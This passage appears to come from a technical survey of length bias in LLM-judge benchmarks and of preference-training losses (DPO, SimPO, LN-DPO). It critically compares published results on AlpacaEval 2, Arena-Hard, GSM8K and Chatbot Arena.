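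D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their own runs. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the fine-tuned model's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its LC win rate rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, its best checkpoint gained 2.5 points on one version of the test and 5.1 on another. They did not test their explanation, and points on the two benchmarks are not equivalent. Longer answers also did not always raise scores. Another run, whose answers grew by 12,669 characters, lost 22.3 points.

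Length control also does not correct the judge's other flaws. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached an LC win rate of 86.5 percent and a raw win rate of 76.9 percent. No preference loss produces such a model by accident, but the result shows that a high score on either measure does not guarantee useful answers.

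### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Papers on preference losses usually report two other benchmarks next to AlpacaEval 2, and both originally left length uncorrected.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Treatment of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | compares with GPT-4 Turbo | LC win rate alongside the raw one |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | compares with a March 2023 GPT-4 | none at first, style control later |
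| MT-Bench | 80, with follow-up questions | grades each answer from 1 to 10 | none |

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. They used GPT-4 Turbo to score the queries on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and kept mostly technical problems. The judge writes its own solution before comparing the two answers on a five-point scale, and it judges each pair in both orders.

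Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested what such a judge rewards. They had GPT-4o mini compress one strong 8B model's answers as far as possible without dropping any factual claim, and the model's Arena-Hard score fell by 63 percent. Making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered the score by only 13 percent. The test used a cheaper judge than the standard one. Even so, a loss that shortens answers starts at a disadvantage on Arena-Hard, so a gain there is stronger evidence than a gain in LC win rate alone.

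The later correction follows a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced for human votes in August 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They add differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model, which removes the estimated effect of these features from each model's rating. Papers published before then, such as SimPO in May 2024, could only report uncorrected Arena-Hard scores.

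In Arena-Hard's own test, asking Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the normal version's 41.7. Asking for more Markdown formatting barely changed the uncorrected score (44.9) but lowered the style-controlled score to 34.9. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the style-controlled score through length or formatting. Neither request raised that score, but the model lost almost 7 points for its formatting.

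A different problem with MT-Bench is that it rarely distinguishes between good models. In Li and colleagues' tests on 20 leading models, it separated 22.6 percent of pairs with confidence, compared with 83.2 percent for the LC win rate and 87.4 percent for Arena-Hard. Models trained with two different losses may therefore get the same MT-Bench score but differ in quality.

### Length bias in newer judges and in people

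Newer judge models still have this problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a preference for verbose answers, regardless of their quality, as a known bias of judge models. Measuring that bias is difficult because longer answers are often better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses pairs where the right choice is known, and subtracts the judge's accuracy when the shorter answer is right from its accuracy when the longer one is right. A judge that is correct 85 percent of the time when the longer answer is right and 60 percent when the shorter one is right has a length bias of 25 points. A judge that picks longer answers only when they are better scores zero. AlpacaEval has no known right answers, so its regression cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for better answers that happen to be longer.

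People still favour long answers too. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model, and visitors compared the models' answers blind. The longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. It won 57 percent when the two answers were close in length and 81 percent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

Some of this preference seems justified. Between two rounds of the study, one model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its gap to a reference model trained by NVIDIA shrank from 207 rating points to 35, even though the ratings already controlled for length and formatting. The model's very short answers had probably been a real fault. Or the control may have been too weak, because a first round of about 800 votes gave only a rough estimate of length's effect. Another model cut its median answer from 519 to 305 tokens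 and stayed level with the reference.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length and quality can share a cause. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes a model's answer both longer and more often right. A regression on observed votes then counts part of the quality as style. They suggest randomized trials to resolve this.

### Telling a correction from tuning

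If a new loss only makes answers shorter, the raw win rate should fall and the LC win rate should stay the same. A rise in both without longer answers is therefore the clearest sign of a real improvement. SamPO's result on Llama 3 8B Instruct fits this pattern.

A rise in the LC win rate alone is harder to interpret. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, adding examples with word limits to the DPO training data of Llama 3 8B shortened its average answer from 188 to 158 words. The LC win rate rose from 13.9 to 15.7 percent while the raw win rate fell from 7.8 to 7.2. The answers may have become better for their length, or the regression may have given too much credit for brevity. AlpacaEval cannot decide between these explanations, so other evidence has to:

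| After the change of loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| LC and raw win rates rise, answers no longer than before | real improvement, as far as the judge can be trusted |
| LC win rate rises, but raw win rate, human votes and verifiable tasks do not | tuning to the metric |
| Answers get shorter, accuracy holds, people like them at least as much | real correction of verbosity |

A developer can tune a model to the metric unintentionally. SimPO has two settings to choose, β and γ, and a developer who picks them by LC win rate will favour whatever scores well under the metric's regression.

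Verifiable tasks have a known right answer, as mathematics problems do. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of such tasks, argues that scoring against known answers is immune to bias from style. Scores on these tasks can also rank models differently from judge models' scores. In experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the run that gained most on length-controlled AlpacaEval (7.6 points) improved its best score on the earlier version of MixEval-Hard by 3.7 points. Another run gained 5.1 points on AlpacaEval but 7.7 on MixEval-Hard.

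But these tasks do not measure everything that users value. In the study by Huang and colleagues, scores on two mathematics competitions had no clear relation to human ratings of the ten models, while Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those ratings. There is no reason to expect a loss that only removes padding to improve a model's mathematics, so an unchanged score does not count against it, but a lower score would because it would mean the shorter answers had lost something that mattered.

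Another easy check is to prompt the model trained with plain DPO for shorter answers. If it then matches the LC win rate of the model trained with the new loss, the new loss has changed little except length.

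## SimPO: average log-likelihood with a fixed margin

SimPO combines length normalization with a fixed target margin and drops the reference model. Meng and colleagues released it in May 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. In all six training setups they reported, SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. On measures that do not adjust for length, its lead ranged from zero to almost 10 points.

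### Matching the reward to generation

DPO rewards an answer for being more likely under the trained model than under the reference model. But only the trained model generates text, so Meng and colleagues argue that the reward should depend on that model alone. They found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer had a higher average log-likelihood under the trained model than the preferred answer.

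DPO's loss allows this. If the reference model favours the rejected answer, DPO's reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the trained model favours that answer less than the reference model does. The figure of almost half therefore partly reflects which answers the reference model already favoured. Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* interprets the reference term as a margin that varies from pair to pair, which SimPO replaces with a constant.

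It is also unclear how closely average log-likelihood matches generation. Beam search often uses it to rank finished candidates, but Meng and colleagues generated their AlpacaEval 2 answers by sampling tokens at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, and their Arena-Hard answers by taking the most likely token at each step. Neither method compares whole answers by average log-likelihood, so support for this reward comes mainly from the experiments.

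The loss for one pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ).

Suppose a preferred answer has 300 tokens averaging −1.0 nats each, and a rejected answer has 100 tokens averaging −1.2. The preferred answer's summed log-likelihood is −300, which is 180 nats lower than the rejected answer's −120, but its average is 0.2 nats per token higher. With β = 2, the reward difference is 0.4, so without a margin the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−0.4) = 0.40. With γ = 1, the target gap is γ/β = 0.5 nats per token. The actual gap is only 0.2, so the weight is above 0.5, at σ(0.6) = 0.65.

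Under a loss that used the sums without a reference model, this pair would count as badly misranked. Closing the gap by changing only the preferred answer would require raising its average log-likelihood per token from −1.0 to −0.4 nats, which raises the typical token probability from 37 to 67 percent. Meng and colleagues warn that such a loss forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences and can make its text degenerate.

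Pairs with a shorter preferred answer have the opposite problem. If we swap the labels in the example, the preferred answer's summed log-likelihood is 180 nats higher, and the pair's weight is practically zero even with β at 0.1. The model then learns almost nothing from the pair, although the preferred answer's tokens are less likely on average. With a summed loss and no reference model, the model therefore learns mainly from pairs in which the longer answer is preferred.

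DPO avoids most of this by subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whatever the lengths. SimPO has no reference model, so it divides by length to make long and short answers comparable. Dropping the reference model also cut run time by about 20 percent and peak memory by about 10 percent compared with a standard DPO implementation, though DPO can match the memory figure by running the reference model in a separate pass.

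### The training setups

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two ways each:

- In the Base setups, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a set of example conversations, and then ran preference training on the existing UltraFeedback pairs.
- In the Instruct setups, they started from the developers' own chat models. For each UltraFeedback prompt they sampled five answers from that model and scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

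Every run made one pass through the data. The SimPO paper added two more Instruct setups in July and September 2024, one with Llama 3 8B and one with Gemma 2 9B. Both used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, to choose the pairs.

### What the ablation isolates

Meng and colleagues removed length normalization and the margin one at a time in the two Mistral setups to see what each contributes. The table gives win rates in percent.

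| Loss | Base: LC | Base: raw | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: LC | Instruct: raw | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without normalization | 11.9 | 13.2 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 16.3 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |

Removing length normalization lowered scores the most. The raw win rate and Arena-Hard score fell along with the length-controlled win rate, so the benchmark's length adjustment cannot explain the drop. Meng and colleagues found that the model trained without normalization wrote long, repetitive text.

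Removing normalization from SimPO produces a summed log-likelihood with no reference model, which is the loss that fails in the worked example. This loss differs from DPO, which has a reference model. The ablation therefore shows that a loss without a reference model needs normalization, but it does not show whether DPO needs it. DPO also sums over tokens, yet it beat the unnormalized SimPO on LC win rate by 3.2 points in one setup and 7.7 in the other.

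The choice of β may have made the unnormalized version look worse. Meng and colleagues list one β for each setup, 2.0 and 2.5 for the two discussed here. If the run without normalization kept that value, it was far too large for summed scores. CPO, a loss from machine translation, provides a partial check because it also sums log-likelihoods without a reference model, though it adds a supervised term. Meng and colleagues tuned its β between 0.01 and 0.1, and its LC win rates were 9.8 and 23.8 percent, below DPO's in both setups. A smaller β therefore does not seem to be enough to make the summed reward work well.

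The margin mattered more in Mistral-Base than in Mistral-Instruct. Setting γ to zero lowered the LC win rate by 4.7 points in Mistral-Base, leaving SimPO only 1.7 points ahead of DPO, and by 1.2 points in Mistral-Instruct, leaving it 4.1 points ahead. This is partly because the chosen γ was 1.6 in Mistral-Base and only 0.3 in Mistral-Instruct, so setting it to zero was a smaller change in the second setup. Most of SimPO's advantage over DPO therefore depended on the margin in Mistral-Base, whereas in Mistral-Instruct most of it came from the average log-likelihood reward, which normalizes by length and uses no reference model.

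### Likelihood, length and what the models write

Meng and colleagues also measured how strongly average log-likelihood rises with length on held-out answers. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalization, which was close to the correlation for the model before preference training. They conclude that removing normalization leads the model to exploit length.

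A plot of the training pairs supports the explanation above. The model trained without normalization still gave the rejected answer a higher average log-likelihood when the preferred answer was shorter. SimPO ranked pairs correctly regardless of which answer was longer.

These correlations describe how the models score existing text, but they are a poor guide to what the models write. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. But on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were 13 to 26 percent longer in three of the four original setups.

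Normalization did not always shorten answers within SimPO either:

| Average answer length | With normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base | 1,868 | 2,345 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Base | 699 | 851 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct | 539 | 679 |

Meng and colleagues cite SimPO's consistently higher LC win rate than raw win rate as further evidence that it exploits length very little. In Mistral-Instruct, however, the LC win rate was lower, at 32.1 percent against 34.8. Even where the pattern holds, it is weak evidence, because length control usually raises the score of any model whose answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. DPO's LC win rate is also higher than its raw win rate in all four setups.

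### Gains over DPO in each setup

The next table shows SimPO's lead over DPO, in percentage points, and how much longer or shorter its AlpacaEval answers were. The raw win rates and answer lengths for Gemma come from Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*.

| Setup | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +6.4 | +8.3 | +6.2 | +26% |
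| Mistral-Instruct | +5.3 | +9.9 | +4.7 | +21% |
| Llama-3-Base | +3.8 | +4.8 | +7.5 | +13% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | +4.4 | +2.6 | +1.2 | −3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM | +5.5 | 0.0 | +1.3 | −11% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | +4.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −9% |

The LC gain is fairly steady, while the other two gains shrink or vanish where SimPO's answers are shorter than DPO's.

In the first three setups, SimPO wrote longer answers than DPO and gained more on the raw win rate than on the LC one. The length adjustment reduced its lead, so it cannot explain these gains. On Arena-Hard, the two methods' 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the three setups. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may still come from length, which the benchmark did not correct for at the time. In Llama-3-Base, where the gain was largest, SimPO's Arena-Hard answers were 25 percent longer than DPO's. CPO's results in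 Mistral-Instruct also suggest that longer answers can raise Arena-Hard scores. CPO beat SimPO on that benchmark, 22.6 to 21.0 percent, but its LC win rate was 8 points lower and its AlpacaEval answers were almost 50 percent longer.

In the last three setups, SimPO kept its lead on the LC win rate but had little or no lead on the other measures. The raw gain of 2.6 points in Llama-3-Instruct is less than two standard errors, and the Arena-Hard intervals overlap. Meng and colleagues suggest that a strong starting model and better preference data narrow the differences between methods, and that SimPO keeps an advantage by producing shorter answers. In the ArmoRM setups, GPT-4 Turbo rated the two methods' answers about equally, and the regression adjusted SimPO's score upward because its answers were shorter.

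That credit may be deserved, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that word limits alone changed one model's length-controlled win rate by a similar amount.

On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO had identical average scores in all four original setups. This is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well, because the benchmark separates models poorly.

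### Votes from users

Meng and colleagues submitted the Gemma model to Chatbot Arena, where human votes ranked it 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma 2 9B. It was first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as of September 16, 2024. Meng and colleagues describe it as on a par with Gemma 2 27B, which is three times larger.

The improvement lasted as more votes came in. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the Arena ranking from June 2025, gives the Gemma model trained with SimPO a rating of 1,234 after 10,548 votes and the original a rating of 1,209. This 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54 percent of direct comparisons. With style control, the two ranked 88th and 103rd, so the gain was not mainly due to style. On hard prompts, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows a smaller lead in October 2025, 1,267 to 1,251, with overlapping margins of error.

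The votes confirm that this round of preference training made the model slightly more popular. They do not show that SimPO worked better than DPO, because the rankings include no version of Gemma 2 9B that Meng and colleagues trained with DPO on the same data. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the raw win rate from 38.1 to 65.4 percent and SimPO raised it to 65.9, so DPO might have done about as well with users.

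### Mathematics and knowledge

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Preference training usually lowered scores on it, whichever loss Meng and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Setup | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
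| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 |

SimPO scored above DPO by about 1 point or less in three setups and below it by 5 to 7 points in the other two. It fell furthest behind DPO in mathematics in Llama-3-Base, the setup where it gained the most on Arena-Hard. These results are hard to reconcile because Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems. The judge may have rewarded better presentation or longer answers more than better reasoning.

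Users of the released Llama 3 model complained about such losses, so Meng and colleagues trained it again with smaller learning rates. They scored these runs with a different test procedure, under which the original model solves more GSM8K problems:

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | LC win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
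| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling SimPO's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised its length-controlled (LC) win rate by 9 points but lowered its mathematics score by almost 20. A developer who looks only at chat benchmarks would choose the higher rate. At the lower rate, SimPO's LC win rate was lower than DPO's, which reached 48.2 percent with the same labels and its own best learning rate.

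The losses therefore depend heavily on how far training moves the model, and SimPO's loss has no reference model to limit that movement. Adding a supervised term on the preferred answer raised the GSM8K score in the ArmoRM setup from 55.7 to 64.1 percent but cut the LC win rate from 53.7 to 41.4 percent.

Gemma, by contrast, kept its mathematics score at every learning rate tried, and it provides the strongest evidence of a real reduction in verbosity. SimPO's version solved 88.0 percent of the GSM8K problems and DPO's solved 88.5 percent, but SimPO's solutions were 13 percent shorter. On MMLU both scored 72.2 percent, and SimPO's answers were 29 percent shorter. The text that SimPO's version left out was evidently unnecessary. This comparison cannot separate the effects of normalization, the margin and the missing reference model, since SimPO changes all three.

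### Tuning the margin

SimPO has one more setting than DPO, and Meng and colleagues tried more combinations for it: twelve for SimPO (two values of β with six of γ) and three values of β for DPO. They also tried four learning rates for each method.

A wider search can raise the best score by luck alone. With AlpacaEval's standard error of about 1.2 points, the best of twelve equally good runs would beat the best of three by about 1 point on average. The true effect is probably smaller, because all runs answer the same prompts and share part of the error. Luck cannot account for a lead of 4 to 6 points.

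A wider search can also find better settings. R-DPO, which adds a per-token length penalty to DPO, was also tuned over twelve combinations, and its LC win rates were still 3.6 to 4.8 points below SimPO's. But its search may have covered the wrong range, because the smallest penalty Meng and colleagues tried was 0.05 per token, ten times the value that removed most of DPO's lengthening on MultiPref. When two answers differ by 200 tokens, that penalty shifts the reward difference by 10, which outweighs most other signals. Later comparisons that train every loss the same way are a fairer test.

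The settings that worked best for SimPO varied widely:

| Setup | β | γ | Target gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

Expressed as ratios of typical token probabilities, these targets range from 1.1 to 2.2. Both Mistral margins lie outside the 0.5 to 1.5 range that Meng and colleagues recommend, and the β and γ in the last row lie outside their original search. A developer with a new model or dataset therefore has little basis for choosing γ in advance. Meng and colleagues call the manual tuning of γ a limitation and suggest finding a way to set it automatically.

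Meng and colleagues also varied γ in the Mistral-Base setup. Raising γ increased reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher reward, but the LC win rate rose at first and then fell. A larger margin also spread out the rewards and lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers. They suspect a trade-off between ranking answers correctly and keeping likelihoods well calibrated. The result weakens another of their arguments, that SimPO produces better answers than DPO because its reward accuracy is higher, since within SimPO higher reward accuracy eventually went along with worse answers.

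*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) points out that SimPO's loss controls only the difference between the two answers' average log-likelihoods. So, like DPO's loss, it does nothing to prevent the fall in likelihood.

The margin also makes training continue to push on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives this effect from SimPO's gradient and argues that it drives token probabilities to extremes whether or not the answer is factual. The derivation does not measure how much harm this does. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, SimPO scored above DPO in three of the four original setups and 2.4 points below it in Mistral-Base, the setup with the largest target gap.

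### Malladi's argument from biased labels

The labels in all these setups come from models, and judge models tend to favour long answers. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, uses this to derive a normalized loss from first principles. The argument has three steps:

1. Assume that the judge's reward grows in proportion to length, so that r_LM(x, y) = |y| · r*(x, y). Here r* is a reward per token, free of the length bias, and it is what training should maximize.
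2. Set r* equal to the average log-likelihood under the desired model, r*(x, y) = log π*(y|x)/|y|.
3. Score each pair by σ(r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)), and train the model to make this score high.

The result is SimPO's loss with β = 1 and no margin. The title refers to infinitely long answers. A language model never finishes writing one, but it can give a tiny probability to each of very many such answers, and these can add up to a large share of the total. Malladi notes that the partition function in DPO's derivation may not exist unless something limits answer length or makes the reward shrink with length. In reinforcement learning, two standard ways to handle endless sequences are to maximize the average reward per step and to discount later rewards. Malladi links discounting to R-DPO.

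Malladi acknowledges the limits of this derivation, which started from length normalization and worked backwards to a justification. Nothing guarantees that r* follows the Bradley-Terry model or that the judge's reward reflects what people want. Decoding also does not find the answer with the highest likelihood, so a model trained this way may not write the answers it scores highest.

The first two steps also conflict. If r* is the average log-likelihood, which is never positive, multiplying it by length gives longer answers a lower reward. This is the reverse of the bias Malladi set out to remove. Adding a large enough constant c to r* fixes this, and the loss stays the same because c cancels when one answer's r* is subtracted from the other's.

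More seriously, the labels still contain the judge's bias. Suppose a 300-token answer has an r* of 0.01 and a 100-token answer has an r* of 0.02. The judge's rewards are 3 and 2, so it prefers the longer answer 73 percent of the time, although the shorter one has twice the reward per token. Training on those labels with the normalized loss raises the longer answer's average log-likelihood above the shorter one's.

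If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss that recovers r* from them has to put the length back in:

−log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + c(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

This summed loss has the same length term as R-DPO but no reference model. Malladi's premise that a judge's reward grows with length therefore supports an explicit length correction better than it supports dividing by length.

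## Adding length normalization to DPO while keeping the reference model

LN-DPO separates length normalization from SimPO's other two changes, since it keeps the reference model and adds no margin. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

In SimPO, length normalization makes up for the missing reference model. LN-DPO keeps the reference model, so its log-ratios all start at zero, and any benefit from dividing by length must come from how they change during training.

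### Why β has to grow with answer length

Dividing by length makes the rewards much smaller. Suppose both answers in a pair have 250 tokens, and training has produced a gap of 30 nats between their log-ratios, or 0.12 nats per token. With β at 0.1, DPO's reward difference is 3 and the pair's weight has fallen to 0.05, so the pair now has little effect on training. With the same β, LN-DPO's reward difference is only 0.012 and the weight is 0.497. LN-DPO would keep widening the gap until it reached thousands of nats.

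The gradient is also 250 times smaller, but this does little to limit how far the model moves, because AdamW, the usual optimizer, largely cancels uniform changes in gradient size. Leaving β unchanged therefore weakens the regularization and lets the model drift much further from the reference. LN-DPO needs a β of 25 to match DPO on this pair.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this correction in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* when they added normalization to a variant of DPO. They raised β from 0.005 to 2.0, a factor of 400, for answers averaging about 360 tokens. They counted fewer tokens in the original UltraFeedback pairs, an average of 269 in the preferred answers and 235 in the rejected ones. For experiments on that dataset, dividing a normalized β by 250 therefore gives a rough equivalent for the summed loss.

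### A wide search with Phi-3 Medium

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium, a 14B model from Microsoft. They trained it on SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from Anthropic's HH data. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers, so the results did not include AlpacaEval's length adjustment.

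For each loss, they searched over four learning rates and either one or three passes through the data, combined with five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. The full grids contain 40, 48 and 192 runs, respectively. The table compares the best model from each search and shows changes relative to DPO's value.

| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
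| Mean reward-model score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |
| Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| KL divergence per token | 0.5 | −17.7% | −3.6% |

LN-DPO shortened the average answer to about 101 tokens and left the score practically unchanged. In a direct comparison on the same prompts, its best model won 49.5 percent of the time and DPO's won 49.0 percent. This looks like a real reduction in verbosity with no change in quality, at least as measured by a small reward model. Weaker regularization cannot explain the reduction, because LN-DPO's best model stayed closer to the starting model than DPO's did, even when the distance is measured per token.

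SimPO did slightly better, beating DPO by 51.1 to 47.5 percent and LN-DPO by 51.1 to 46.4 percent. Since LN-DPO also normalizes for length, SimPO's advantage over it must come from its margin, its lack of a reference model, or its hyperparameter search, which covered four times as many settings.

The shortening also depended on good settings. Among the best quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

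Ahrabian and colleagues recommend the normalized losses mainly because they are less sensitive to hyperparameters. The 75th-percentile run in LN-DPO's search beat its DPO counterpart, 51.8 to 45.7 percent, and many DPO runs did no better than the starting model. But the two searches covered different strengths of regularization. For 120-token responses, LN-DPO's β values of 1.0 to 3.5 correspond to values of 0.008 to 0.029 in standard DPO, which doesn't divide by length. Only the lowest of the five DPO values, 0.01, falls in that range, and the highest is 0.5.

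DPO's scores tended to improve as β fell, and LN-DPO did best with β between 1.0 and 2.0, which is equivalent to 0.008 to 0.017 for DPO's summed log-ratios. Both losses therefore seem to work best with similar regularization, and DPO's grid contained more values that were too strong. The conversion is rough because it uses the length of DPO's outputs, which may differ from that of the training answers. Even so, part of LN-DPO's apparent robustness probably comes from the choice of β values.

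Ahrabian and colleagues argue for dividing by length because the variance of the log-ratio grows with the number of tokens, even though the reference model already provides an implicit normalization. However, dividing by length does not equalize this variance. If each token's log-ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the sum would have a standard deviation of 5 nats at 100 tokens and 10 at 400. The averages would have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.025, so the shorter answer would have the noisier reward. Dividing by the square root of the length would make the standard deviations equal.

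Log-likelihoods tend to fall during DPO, and the better argument for LN-DPO is that, like SamPO, it cancels any part of that fall that all tokens share equally.

### The comparison behind Tülu 3

LN-DPO became a common choice in open models largely through *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's public recipe for turning Llama 3.1 into a chat model. Its 8B and 70B models both use LN-DPO, with β = 5 and one epoch over the preference data.

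The developers chose the loss by training an early version of their model on UltraFeedback. They averaged its scores over a broad set of tests, including ones of knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, so AlpacaEval had only a small influence. The last column of the table shows each normalized β divided by 250.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score | Summed equivalent of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
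| Before preference training | – | – | – | 55.7 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 | 0.1 |
| LN-DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 | 0.008 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 | 0.02 |
| LN-DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 | 0.04 |
| LN-DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 | 0.06 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 | 0.02 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 | 0.02 |

SimPO scored 51.8 and 52.9 in two runs of one epoch each. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 54.5 and 55.5. LN-DPO was the only loss that improved on the starting model, so the developers tuned it further and adopted it.

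Their table is weak evidence for normalization, though. It includes one run of plain DPO and six of LN-DPO, and the best LN-DPO run is the only one of the seven that stopped after one epoch. With the same β and learning rate but three epochs, LN-DPO scored 53.4, below plain DPO. Stopping earlier therefore added 3.9 points, and plain DPO might have gained from it too.

Regularization also differed. In the four runs that share DPO's learning rate and number of epochs, LN-DPO's score rose steadily with β, from 46.8 to 55.7. DPO's β of 0.1 would correspond to an LN-DPO β of about 25, higher than any value in the table. As LN-DPO approached that strength, its lead over DPO came to half a point. The scores of five supervised training runs that differed only in random seed spanned 0.3 points, so a half-point lead based on one run of each method means little. The clearest result in the table is that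 long training with weak regularization harmed this model.

*Tulu 3* gives a different reason for normalization, which is that it helps counter the preference for length in human and model labels. Its comparison of losses does not test this because it reports no answer lengths. The developers also used LN-DPO to select the final mixture of preference data. That mixture may therefore suit LN-DPO better than other losses, which could bias comparisons that use the published data.

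### Later recipes and a mistaken description

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this recipe to compare five open preference datasets on eight models. They set β to 5 for seven models and to 0.5 for the smallest, OLMo 2 1B. For six of the models, they took the settings from the developers' papers. A β of 5 would be extremely high for plain DPO, so several of those developers probably used a normalized loss too.

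Djuhera and colleagues incorrectly describe the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized". The original loss uses summed log-ratios, and they trained with a separate option that divides these sums by length, which would be unnecessary if DPO already did so.

The error may go back to *Tulu 3*, where a footnote credits the normalized loss to the original DPO paper. Djuhera and colleagues cite both works for their remark. They were contrasting DPO with supervised training, where averaging over the tokens in a batch can give short and long examples unequal influence. DPO avoids that problem without length normalization because its loss has one term per pair, whatever else is in the batch.

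Every run in their study used the normalized loss, so the results show the effect of the data but not of normalization. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0 depending on the dataset. This spread of almost 4 points is larger than the 2.1-point gap between the best LN-DPO run and the DPO run in *Tulu 3*, though the two sets of benchmarks differ.

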